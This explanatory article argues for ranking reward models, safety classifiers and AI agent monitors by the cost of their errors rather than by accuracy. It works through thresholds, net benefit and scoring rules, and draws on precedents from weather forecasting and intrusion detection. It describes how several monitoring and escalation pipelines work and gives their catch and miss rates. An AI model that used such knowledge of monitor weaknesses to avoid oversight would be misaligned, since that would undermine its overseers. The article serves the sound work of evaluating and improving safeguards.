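# Judging reward models, safety classifiers and AI monitors by the cost of their errors

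## What reward models, safety classifiers and monitors do, and how they are scored

Reward models, safety classifiers and monitors are machine learning models that judge the work of another AI system. A reward model scores the system's outputs, and developers use the scores to train the system or to choose among its outputs. A safety classifier labels requests or responses as harmful or harmless so a service can block the harmful ones. A monitor watches an AI agent, which is a system that carries out tasks by running commands and using tools. If the monitor raises an alarm, the agent's work can be reviewed, handed to a person or stopped.

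Researchers usually compare such models by how often they are right. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to go through 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and record how they evaluated yes-or-no classifiers. Accuracy, the share of test cases a model judges correctly, was the most common measure at two of the conferences: ICML, which covers machine learning in general, and FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability.

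Accuracy counts every error the same, though some errors do much more harm than others. A safety classifier that wastes a student's time by refusing a harmless chemistry question loses as much accuracy as one that lets through a request for help with a weapon. Decision-weighted loss instead measures the average harm from the actions that a model's outputs lead to. The question is whether developers should rank reward models, safety classifiers and monitors by this loss rather than by accuracy, and whether the answer is the same for all three.

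### What each output triggers

A reward model changes what an AI system learns or which of its responses a user sees. The system that developers train or select this way is called a "policy" because it amounts to a rule that turns inputs into outputs.

Reward models learn from preferences. In the usual recipe, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues set out in *RewardBench 2* (2025), people or automated judges compare two responses to the same prompt and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected. The reward model learns to give each response a single number, *r*. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for analysing paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into the probability that the first response wins:

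$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the responses. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the chosen response, so it is 0.13 if the model scores that response two points above the other and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the scores, a wrong verdict on style counts as much as an equally confident wrong verdict on dangerous medical advice.

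Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model in a training loop. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, commonly the policy before this training. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this penalty as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

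Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without changing the policy's weights. The policy generates N responses, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. If four responses score 1.2, 0.4, 2.9 and 2.7, the user receives the third.

A safety classifier determines whether a service blocks a request or response. The classifier typically produces a score, and the service blocks anything that scores above a threshold the developer picks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests classifiers that protect the Claude models. The researchers set the thresholds so that each classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of people's real chats with ChatGPT, and then compared how many attacks got past each classifier. Lower thresholds would have stopped more attacks but also refused more ordinary users.

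Monitors watch agents while they work on a task. The monitor is now commonly a language model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The response to an alarm varies between systems. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) mentions automated safeguards and human review. OpenAI's internal system, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), starts with activation probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal signals. A reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation follow, and people respond at the end.

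OpenAI runs a monitor that can stop a conversation for outside developers who build on its models. After a stop, OpenAI's guide for those developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, tells them to stop sending actions and have a person compare what the agent did with what the user wanted. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a check that examines risky actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer path. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. Anthropic calls this check a classifier, but it functions as a monitor because it watches an agent at work and can hand the task to a person.

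### Counting right and wrong judgements

A yes-or-no judgement has four possible outcomes. Suppose a safety classifier sees 1,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful:

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (50) | 40 catches | 10 misses |
| Harmless request (950) | 19 false alarms | 931 correct passes |

The classifier's accuracy is 97.1%, since 971 of its 1,000 judgements are correct. The base rate is the share of cases that are truly harmful, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. The catch rate is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, 40 of 50, or 80%. Papers also call it recall or the true positive rate, and many give its complement, the miss rate or false negative rate. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of *harmless* cases that the classifier flags, 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are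 harmful, 40 of 59, or 68%.

Precision is easy to confuse with the false alarm rate, but a classifier can do well on one and badly on the other. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports results for one safety classifier on WildJailbreak, a set of test prompts. Precision was 99.0% and the catch rate was 96.7%, yet the classifier flagged 9.05% of the harmless prompts. These figures imply that about nine in ten of the test prompts were harmful. If one request in a hundred were harmful, and the catch rate and false alarm rate stayed the same, precision would fall to about 10%. The paper also reports an F1 score of 97.9%. F1, a common summary score, is the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate, so it also depends on the share of prompts that are harmful.

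The catch rate and false alarm rate do not depend on the base rate in this way, so researchers can measure them on separate collections of harmful and harmless cases. Anthropic did this for the check in Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the check blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, a catch rate of 89%. In an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. These rates are not enough to calculate precision or accuracy in daily use, which also depend on how often agents attempt something dangerous. Both rates still depend on which harmful and harmless cases the testers collect. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 18 safety classifiers, gives separate rates for users' prompts, models' reasoning and final responses. On prompts, the classifier PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58% of the unsafe cases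 and flagged 9.11% of the safe ones.

Unlike all of these measures, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't need a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, if two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

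The corresponding measure for reward models is ranking accuracy, the share of test prompts on which the model scores the better response above the worse ones. What counts as a good score depends on the number of responses per prompt. RewardBench 2 mostly sets one correct response against three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% when there are only two responses.

A model can order cases well and still give misleading probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated classifier gives each of 100 requests a 20% chance of being harmful, about 20 of them will be. If 40 are harmful, the classifier understates the danger, whatever its AUROC. The scores of a Bradley-Terry reward model are not probabilities. Adding 100 to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so a single score of 3 has no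 fixed meaning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a developer needs to convert such scores into probabilities before using them to decide what to block.

### Cost, regret and the choice of a model

Decision-weighted loss scores each judgement by the consequences of the action it leads to. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms and correct judgements add no loss, the ten misses by the classifier in the table count as 100 false alarms. Adding the 19 actual false alarms gives a total loss of 119, or 0.119 per request.

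Regret is how much worse the chosen action turns out than the best available one. In this example, letting a harmful request through has a regret of ten, and blocking a harmless one has a regret of one. In best-of-N sampling, if the reward model picks a response worth 6 to the user and the best one in the sample was worth 9, the regret is 3. Average regret equals decision-weighted loss when the best action has zero loss. They differ when even the best action incurs some loss, as when a justified alarm takes up an hour of a reviewer's time. That hour counts toward the loss but not the regret, because no better choice would have saved it.

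Selection regret is the performance a developer loses by deploying the model a metric ranks first instead of the one that works best. Suppose a second classifier misses only 2 of the 50 harmful requests but raises 57 false alarms. Its accuracy is 94.1%, three points below that of the first classifier, but its total cost is lower, at 77 against 119. A developer who chose by accuracy would deploy the first classifier, with a selection regret equivalent to 42 false alarms per thousand requests. If a miss were only as bad as one false alarm, the first classifier would have a cost of 29 and the second 59, so choosing by accuracy would select the better classifier and the selection regret would be zero.

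Developers use metrics to choose models, so selection regret is a suitable test for any metric, including decision-weighted loss. A metric can rank the weakest candidates at random and still produce no selection regret, provided it ranks the best one first. It can also correlate well with real performance across a hundred candidates and still lead a developer to choose the wrong one of the best two. Selection regret is hard to measure because finding out which reward model works best requires training a policy with each of them. Malik and colleagues see the purpose of a benchmark as avoiding that training.

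*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors that read a language model's internal activations, gives a small example of how choosing a monitor by AUROC can mean choosing the worse one for a particular threshold. The researchers tried a training objective that concentrated on false alarm rates of 10% or less. It lowered the monitor's AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at a threshold meant to keep false alarms within 10%, it raised the catch rate from 77.8% to 81.1% and lowered the false alarm rate. The evidence is thin, because the researchers had already looked at the test results, and a version for a 5% limit, which they fixed separately, cut the catch rate from 71.9% to 57.4%.

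### Where the costs enter

A developer can apply error costs to finished models, when comparing candidates or setting a threshold, or build them into the loss that a model minimises during training. Flores and colleagues treat these as separate matters. Practitioners rarely train a classifier on accuracy directly. They use squared error or log loss, largely because these are differentiable, so an optimiser can work out which small changes to the model will reduce them. They then have to decide how to evaluate the result. A classifier trained on ordinary log loss may have a lower cost than one trained on a table of costs, so good reasons for scoring by cost don't settle whether training on cost helps.

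The calculations above assign costs to errors on a fixed dataset, where the model's output on one case doesn't affect the next. In a running system, it does. OpenAI's monitor reviews agents while they carry on working, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor raises an alarm. On a fixed dataset, that alarm counts as a catch, even though it doesn't undo the action. The cost of a false alarm also varies. After one wrong block, Anthropic's coding agent only has to retry, but a third in a row stops the agent and calls in a person. Reward models affect later cases by design, because RLHF steers the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses unlike any in the test set. Closed-loop evaluation, which means testing a model inside the running system, captures these effects but requires running the whole system for every candidate.

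## How error costs and base rates change which detector is best

In July 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of three months of experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools them into one table:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 |
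| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. That forecaster would also have missed all 51 tornadoes.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce replied in November with a short paper, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, which proposed two measures. The first was an index of skill, equal to the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. Finley scores 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.52, and a forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores zero. The second was the average profit per forecast, which is the total gain from correct warnings minus the total loss from false alarms, divided by the number of forecasts. Finley gave 28 correct warnings and 72 false alarms, so his forecasts were worth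 having if the gain from a correct warning was more than 72/28, or about 2.6, times the loss from a false alarm. Murphy thinks this was quite possibly the first analytical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts. *Looking Into the i of the Storm* (Beh, 2024) quotes Peirce's remark that questions with more than two possible answers would make it necessary to "assign relative values or measures to the different kinds of mistakes". Peirce claimed to have a solution for that case but didn't print it.

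### From a table of costs to a threshold

A cost matrix lists how bad each combination of action and truth is. For a monitor, it has four entries:

| | Action is harmful | Action is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags it | *c*<sub>TP</sub> | *c*<sub>FP</sub> |
| Monitor lets it pass | *c*<sub>FN</sub> | *c*<sub>TN</sub> |

The subscripts stand for true positive, false positive, false negative and true negative. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, requires only that a wrong judgement cost more than a right one, so *c*<sub>FN</sub> > *c*<sub>TP</sub> and *c*<sub>FP</sub> > *c*<sub>TN</sub>. If flagging a harmless action cost less than letting it pass, it would be best to flag every action, which requires no detector.

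Suppose an action has probability *p* of being harmful. Flagging it has an expected cost of *p c*<sub>TP</sub> + (1 − *p*) *c*<sub>FP</sub>, and letting it pass has an expected cost of *p c*<sub>FN</sub> + (1 − *p*) *c*<sub>TN</sub>. Write C<sub>FN</sub> for *c*<sub>FN</sub> − *c*<sub>TP</sub>, the extra cost of a miss over a catch, and C<sub>FP</sub> for *c*<sub>FP</sub> − *c*<sub>TN</sub>, the extra cost of a false alarm over a correct pass. Flagging is then cheaper when *p* C<sub>FN</sub> > (1 − *p*) C<sub>FP</sub>, which rearranges to

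$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}} = \frac{1}{1+k}, \qquad k = \frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}}$$

Here *k* is the cost ratio, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. The threshold depends on the four costs only through *k*. If *k* is 1, the monitor should flag any action that is more likely harmful than not. If *k* is 19, it should flag any action with more than a 5% chance of being harmful. If *k* is 100, the threshold is just under 1%, so the monitor should flag even an action that is 98% likely to be harmless.

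*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same threshold for doctors from the benefit of treating a sick patient and the loss from treating a healthy one. It describes the ratio of these two as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. The formula doesn't give a value for *k*, so two developers who disagree about *k* should set different thresholds on the same monitor.

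The rule needs calibrated probabilities. Elkan advises finding the threshold by experiment when a model's probabilities are too extreme. Flores and colleagues cite a theoretical result that choosing the best threshold this way amounts to recalibrating the model.

A change in the base rate can also make a well-calibrated model miscalibrated. Elkan proves how to correct for this, assuming that harmful and harmless cases each look the same as before. The simplest way to apply the correction is to multiply the model's odds by the new base-rate odds and divide by the old ones. Suppose developers train a monitor on equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions, and it gives an action a 90% chance of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one action in a thousand is harmful in use, the odds become 9 to 999, a probability of 0.89%. At a cost ratio of 100, the monitor should let that action pass.

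Elkan also warns against measuring the entries of a cost matrix from different baselines. In a matrix distributed with a well-known German credit dataset, lending to someone who defaults costs 5, turning away someone who would have repaid costs 1, and both correct decisions cost 0. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whoever applied, so Elkan argues that the two entries for refusal must be equal. The published figures are in effect regrets, the extra cost of each decision compared with the best one for that applicant. They still always lead to the right decision, because subtracting the same amount from the costs of both options doesn't change which is lower. But their totals can be misleading when comparing different groups of customers. Elkan takes one bank that lends to four people who all repay, and another that approves one good and one bad applicant and refuses one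 of each. The banks' assets end up 8 apart, but the difference calculated from the matrix is 6. Regrets are therefore enough to compare two monitors on the same log of actions, but comparing the total costs of two deployments requires actual costs.

### Accuracy as the equal-cost case

The expected cost per case follows from the base rate, which Flores and colleagues write as π, and the detector's two error rates:

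$$\text{expected cost} = C_{FN}\,\pi\,(1 - \text{catch rate}) + C_{FP}\,(1-\pi)\,(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Flores and colleagues scale the costs so that a false alarm costs *c* and a miss costs 1 − *c*, which makes *c* the threshold for a calibrated detector. They subtract the cost that even a perfect detector would incur, which is the same for every candidate on the same data. They call the result regret, because a perfect detector would score zero.

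At *c* = 1/2 both errors cost a half, so regret is half the share of cases the detector gets wrong, and

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - 2 \times \text{regret}$$

Finley got 3.4% of his forecasts wrong, which is an accuracy of 96.6% and a regret of 1.7%. Choosing a detector by accuracy therefore means choosing it by cost, assuming a miss is exactly as bad as a false alarm.

Peirce's index of skill, the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, also has a cost ratio built in. It ranks detectors in the same order as expected cost does when *k* equals the number of harmless cases per harmful one. In Finley's data that is 2,752/51, or about 54. This ratio depends on how rare tornadoes are, not on how much damage they do.

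### Two monitors and a million actions

Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 1,000 are harmful. Monitor A misses 400 of the harmful ones and raises 500 false alarms, so its accuracy is 99.91%. Monitor B misses only 50 but raises 9,990 false alarms, so its accuracy is about 99.0%. A monitor that never flags anything is 99.90% accurate. Judged by accuracy, A is barely better than no monitor, and B is clearly worse than no monitor.

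Counting costs in false alarms gives a different picture:

| Cost ratio *k* | Monitor A | Monitor B | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 10,040 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 4,500 | 10,490 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 40,500 | 14,990 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 400,500 | 59,990 | 1,000,000 |

B catches 350 more harmful actions than A but raises 9,490 more false alarms, so it is the better monitor if a miss is worse than 9,490/350, or about 27, false alarms. A developer who is sure that a miss is at least 50 times as bad as a false alarm can choose B without knowing whether the true ratio is 50 or 5,000. If the plausible range runs from 10 to 100, either monitor could be better. A later section covers scores that average over such a range.

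The base rate matters as much as the cost ratio. If only 100 of the million actions were harmful and both monitors kept their catch rates and false alarm rates, the break-even cost ratio would rise from 27 to about 271. At a cost ratio of 100, A would then cost about 4,500 and B about 10,500. Having no monitor would cost 10,000, slightly less than using B. If 10,000 actions were harmful, B would be better than A at any cost ratio above 2.7.

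None of this would show up on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) shows that the curve's shape doesn't depend on the base rate. The curve is enough to choose between two detectors when one has both a higher catch rate and a lower false alarm rate. A and B are each better on one rate, so choosing between them requires a base rate and a cost ratio.

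Accuracy can also mislead when harmful cases are much more common in the test set than in real use. On 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless actions, A would make about 400 errors and B about 60, giving accuracies of 80% and 97%. Accuracy now favours B, although neither monitor has changed. Each harmless action in this test stands for 999 in real use, so counting all test errors equally amounts to treating a miss as 999 times as costly as a false alarm in deployment. A developer who thinks the true ratio is 10 would pick the wrong monitor if they relied on accuracy in this test.

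Some developers may want a score that reads like accuracy but accounts for the costs of errors. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) gives each harmful case a weight of C<sub>FN</sub> and each harmless case a weight of C<sub>FP</sub>, then computes the weighted share of correct judgements. The paper proves that this weighted accuracy ranks detectors in the same order as total cost when all misses share one cost and all false alarms share another. When a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, A scores 96.3%, B scores 98.6% and the monitor that never flags scores 90.9%.

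Lombardo and colleagues also reject the common view that accuracy fails on rare events because the classes are imbalanced, which leads many researchers to rebalance the data. A detector that always gives the majority answer doesn't deserve a penalty for that alone. If a miss were no worse than a false alarm, a detector that never raised an alarm would be better than Monitor B, and accuracy would correctly rank it higher.

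### Net benefit

Medical researchers have faced the same problem with diagnostic tests. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a new test with 10% higher specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) but a 5% lower catch rate than the old one. Those figures aren't enough to choose between the tests. If the differences are in percentage points and one patient in ten has the disease, the new test gives 90 fewer false alarms per thousand patients but misses five more sick people. It is the better test unless a miss is more than 18 times as bad as a false alarm.

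Net benefit puts this trade into a single number. For *N* cases and a threshold *t*,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{catches}}{N} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Since *t*/(1 − *t*) equals 1/*k*, the formula counts catches and subtracts 1/*k* of a catch for each false alarm. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* shows that the result is Peirce's average profit divided by the profit from one correct warning. The division helps because the profit and the loss usually can't be measured separately, but a doctor may be able to say at what risk treatment becomes worthwhile. According to *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis*, Vickers and colleagues introduced decision curve analysis in 2006, and a search for it in the medical database PubMed found more than 3,400 results from 2022 alone.

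At a cost ratio of 100, Monitor A has a net benefit of 600 − 500/100 = 595 per million actions, and B has 950 − 9,990/100 = 850. Switching from A to B is therefore worth as much as catching 255 more harmful actions with no extra false alarms. A perfect monitor would score 1,000 and one that never flags anything would score zero, so a monitor with a negative score is worse than no monitor. At a ratio of 10, B falls below zero, with a score of 950 − 999 = −49.

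Flores and colleagues prove the exact link with regret:

$$\text{net benefit} = \pi - \frac{\text{regret}}{1-c}$$

On the same data and at the same cost ratio, π and *c* are constants, so the detector with the highest net benefit always has the lowest regret. Regret measures a detector's distance from perfect judgement, while net benefit measures its gain over doing nothing, which is often the more useful comparison for someone deciding whether to install a monitor.

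### When two misses do not weigh the same

So far every miss has had the same cost. Elkan gives an example where the cost varies, in which a bank decides whether to approve a credit card transaction of *x* dollars. Approving a fraudulent transaction loses the bank *x*, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of *x*. Refusing a legitimate transaction costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20 because it may prevent further fraud. By the same comparison of expected costs, the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds (20 + 0.02*x*)/(40 + 1.02*x*). This threshold is 23% for a $50 purchase and 3.8% for a $1,000 purchase.

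An AI agent's actions vary at least as much, since deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer database may both count as harmful. In such cases the total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual errors, and the four counts of a confusion matrix are not enough to calculate it. Lombardo and colleagues simulated costs that vary from case to case and found that weighted accuracy, computed from average costs, still tracked total cost closely in almost all the scenarios they examined.

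Counting every miss at the average harm can, however, favor the wrong detector when its misses are concentrated among the worst cases. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 harmful actions are catastrophes, each as bad as 10,000 false alarms, and that the other 990 are each as bad as 10. The average harmful action is then as bad as about 110 false alarms. If every miss is counted at that average, Monitor A's errors are as bad as about 44,500 false alarms and B's are as bad as about 15,500, so B looks much better. But suppose A catches all ten catastrophes and B misses two. A's 400 misses then count for 4,000 and its false alarms for 500, a total of 4,500. B's two missed catastrophes count for 20,000, its other 48 misses for 480 and its false alarms for 9,990, a total of 30,470.

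To find this out, a tester has to record the severity of each harmful case as well as its label. With only ten catastrophes in the test, the ranking also depends on a handful of cases. Setting a separate threshold for each action is harder still, because the detector must estimate the severity in advance. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, describes work with Zadrozny on a system that learns to predict both the probability and the cost for each new case.

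### Intrusion detectors as a precedent

Computer security researchers studied these questions more than twenty years ago for intrusion detection systems, which watch a network or a computer's logs and raise an alarm at signs of a break-in. Like monitors for AI agents, these systems scan large amounts of mostly ordinary activity for rare harmful events and send their alarms to a person.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small installation with a few dozen users and one security officer. It produces 1,000,000 log records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records, so the base rate is about 2 in 100,000 records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about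 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson expected the officer to stop paying attention long before the share fell that low. The evidence for this came from power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had yet run experiments on how people respond to false alarms in intrusion detection.

Axelsson's argument concerns precision, which can favour a different detector than expected cost does. About 55% of Monitor A's alarms are real, compared with 9% of B's. At a cost ratio of 100, B still has a far lower expected cost, provided that someone acts on every alarm. If reviewers learned to ignore more than about 30% of B's alarms while acting on all of A's, B would lose its advantage, even if an ignored false alarm cost nothing. A cost matrix with fixed entries leaves this effect out, so a developer who scores monitors by cost has to check separately how people respond to the volume of alarms.

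Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, used a decision tree to combine a detector's ROC curve with the costs of its errors and the base rate of intrusions. The person who receives an alarm can respond or ignore it, and can also respond when there is no alarm. The expected cost assumes the cheaper choice in each situation. With *p* as the base rate of intrusions, α as the false alarm rate, β as the miss rate and *C* as the cost ratio, the cost per session is

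$$\min\{C\beta p,\ (1-\alpha)(1-p)\} + \min\{C(1-\beta)p,\ \alpha(1-p)\}$$

The first term covers sessions without an alarm and the second covers sessions with one. When it is best to follow the detector, the formula reduces to *C*β*p* + α(1 − *p*), which is the earlier expected cost measured in units of the cost of one false alarm.

Ulvila and Gaffney calculated the expected cost of using detectors modelled on two entries in a 1998 evaluation sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The evaluation simulated traffic at an Air Force base, with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions. They assumed that a missed intrusion was 500 times as costly as a false alarm. At its best setting, the better detector caught 72% of intrusions and raised 15 false alarms per 100,000 harmless sessions. Its expected cost per session was 0.009 times the cost of a false alarm, compared with about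 0.033 times if the operator ignored every alarm. The best setting depended on the base rate. If intrusions were rarer than about 7 in 100 million sessions, the operator should ignore the detector, and if they were more common than about 7 in 1,000, the operator should treat every session as an intrusion.

One of the two detectors had the better ROC curve throughout, so it was never the worse choice. But the size of its advantage, and therefore how much an operator should pay for it, depended on the base rate and the cost ratio. Above 7 intrusions in 1,000 sessions it had no advantage, because the operator would respond to everything anyway. Ulvila and Gaffney concluded that nobody should judge such systems by the area under the ROC curve or by the false alarm rate alone.

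The weaker detector was also worth keeping. If the two detectors erred independently, responding to an alarm from either one would cut the expected cost from 0.009 to about 0.005. Two independent copies of the better detector would bring it below 0.003. Independence is a strong assumption, since an attack that one detector misses may be hard for others to detect too. Still, the result means that a developer who already runs one monitor should judge a second by how much adding it lowers the expected cost, and the best addition may not be the monitor that scores best alone.

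## How to score a detector when the costs are uncertain

A cost-based score needs a cost ratio, and people who use the same monitor may disagree about it. Whoever sets the ratio can then decide which monitor wins. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and two monitors estimate the probability that each action is harmful:

| | Estimated probability | Actions | Of which harmful |
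|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor D | 55% | 100 | 55 |
| | 5% | 900 | 45 |
| Monitor E | 20% | 500 | 100 |
| | 0% | 500 | 0 |

Both monitors are calibrated. If the developer flags only the actions in each monitor's higher group, D misses 45 harmful actions and raises 45 false alarms, while E misses none and raises 400. If a miss is as bad as five false alarms, D's errors are equivalent to 270 false alarms and E's to 400. If a miss is as bad as ten, D's are equivalent to 495 and E's still to 400. The monitors tie when a miss is as bad as about 7.9 false alarms, so a developer who prefers one monitor can argue for a ratio that favors it.

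### When no costs are needed

Developers can skip this argument if one detector has the better ROC curve everywhere, as one of Ulvila and Gaffney's two intrusion detectors did. With well-chosen thresholds, that detector's errors never cost more than the other's.

Such cases seem to be uncommon. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) cites a comparison of several classifiers on ten standard datasets, in which one classifier dominated the others on only one dataset. Hand attributes this to developers improving classifiers in small steps, so that the candidates tend to have similar curves, and similar curves usually cross. The curves of D and E also cross. If the developer chooses at random among actions with equal scores, D catches 55% of harmful actions at a 5% false alarm rate, while E catches about 11%. At a 44% false alarm rate, D catches about 74% and E catches all of them.

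### The cost ratios inside familiar scores

A standard metric still implies a choice of cost ratio. Accuracy uses a ratio of one, and several other popular scores average over many ratios. To see which ratios they include, let a false alarm cost *c* and a miss cost 1 − *c*, as before. The cost ratio is then (1 − *c*)/*c*, and *c* is also the right threshold for a calibrated detector. *R*(*c*) is the detector's regret when the user sets the threshold at *c*.

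The Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability *s* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one. It is also twice the regret averaged evenly over all values of *c*:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{average of } (y-s)^2 = 2\int_0^1 R(c)\,dc$$

For example, suppose a monitor gives a harmful action a 30% chance of being harmful. Users with thresholds below 30% flag it, and users with a higher threshold *c* miss it at a cost of 1 − *c*. Adding up that cost over every *c* from 0.3 to 1 gives 0.7²/2, which is half the squared error. If the action is harmless and the prediction is the same, users with thresholds below 30% raise a false alarm at a cost of *c*. Adding up that cost over every *c* from 0 to 0.3 gives 0.3²/2, again half the squared error.

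Averaging evenly over *c* puts half the weight on cost ratios between 1/3 and 3, and only 1% on ratios above 99. If a miss by a monitor is as bad as a hundred false alarms, the Brier score mostly measures how the monitor would perform for people who weigh the two errors quite differently.

Log loss, the standard training loss for classifiers, gives extreme ratios more weight:

$$\text{log loss} = \int_0^1 \frac{R(c)}{c\,(1-c)}\,dc$$

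Dividing by *c*(1 − *c*) spreads the weight evenly over the logarithm of the cost ratio, so ratios from 10 to 100 count as much as ratios from 1 to 10 or from 100 to 1,000. As a result, log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, and a monitor that gives zero probability to a harmful action has an infinite loss.

AUROC appears to need no costs at all, since it measures only how well a detector orders cases. But Hand proved that, for a calibrated detector, it is also an average of regret:

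$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } R(s)}{2\,\pi\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here π is the base rate, and the average is over the scores *s* that the detector gives to the test cases. The detector's own scores take the place of *c*, so the cost ratios differ between two detectors on the same data. For Monitor D, nine-tenths of the weight goes to *c* = 0.05, a cost ratio of 19, and the rest goes to *c* = 0.55, a ratio of about 0.8. For Monitor E, half goes to *c* = 0.2, a ratio of 4, and half to *c* = 0, where false alarms cost nothing. Hand says this is like measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers.

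Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every detector:

$$H = 1 - \frac{\int_0^1 R(c)\,u(c)\,dc}{\int_0^1 R_0(c)\,u(c)\,dc}$$

The function *u*(*c*) gives the weight of each value of *c*. *R*(*c*) is now the regret at the best available threshold, and *R*₀(*c*) is the regret of the better of two policies that ignore the input, flagging everything or flagging nothing. The score is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a useless one. Hand wants researchers to choose *u* from what they know about the problem, and also report results under a default *u* so that others can compare them. The default is *u*(*c*) = 6*c*(1 − *c*), the Beta(2,2) distribution, which peaks where both errors cost the same. Hand admits this default is partly arbitrary.

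The scores disagree about D and E:

| | Monitor D | Monitor E | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.750 | 0.778 | E |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.068 | 0.080 | D |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.247 | 0.250 | D |
| H-measure (higher is better) | 0.23 | 0.05 | D |

D's lead is large on the H-measure, which gives most of its weight to ratios near one, and almost disappears on log loss, which gives more weight to the high ratios where E is better. None of the four numbers shows a developer that the choice depends on whether a miss is worse than 7.9 false alarms.

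*A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) proposes a different default for unbalanced data, in which the weights peak at a cost ratio set by the base rate. With 100 harmful actions in 1,000, the peak is at nine, because there are nine harmless actions for each harmful one. Like Peirce's index of skill, this default depends on how rare a harm is and not on its severity.

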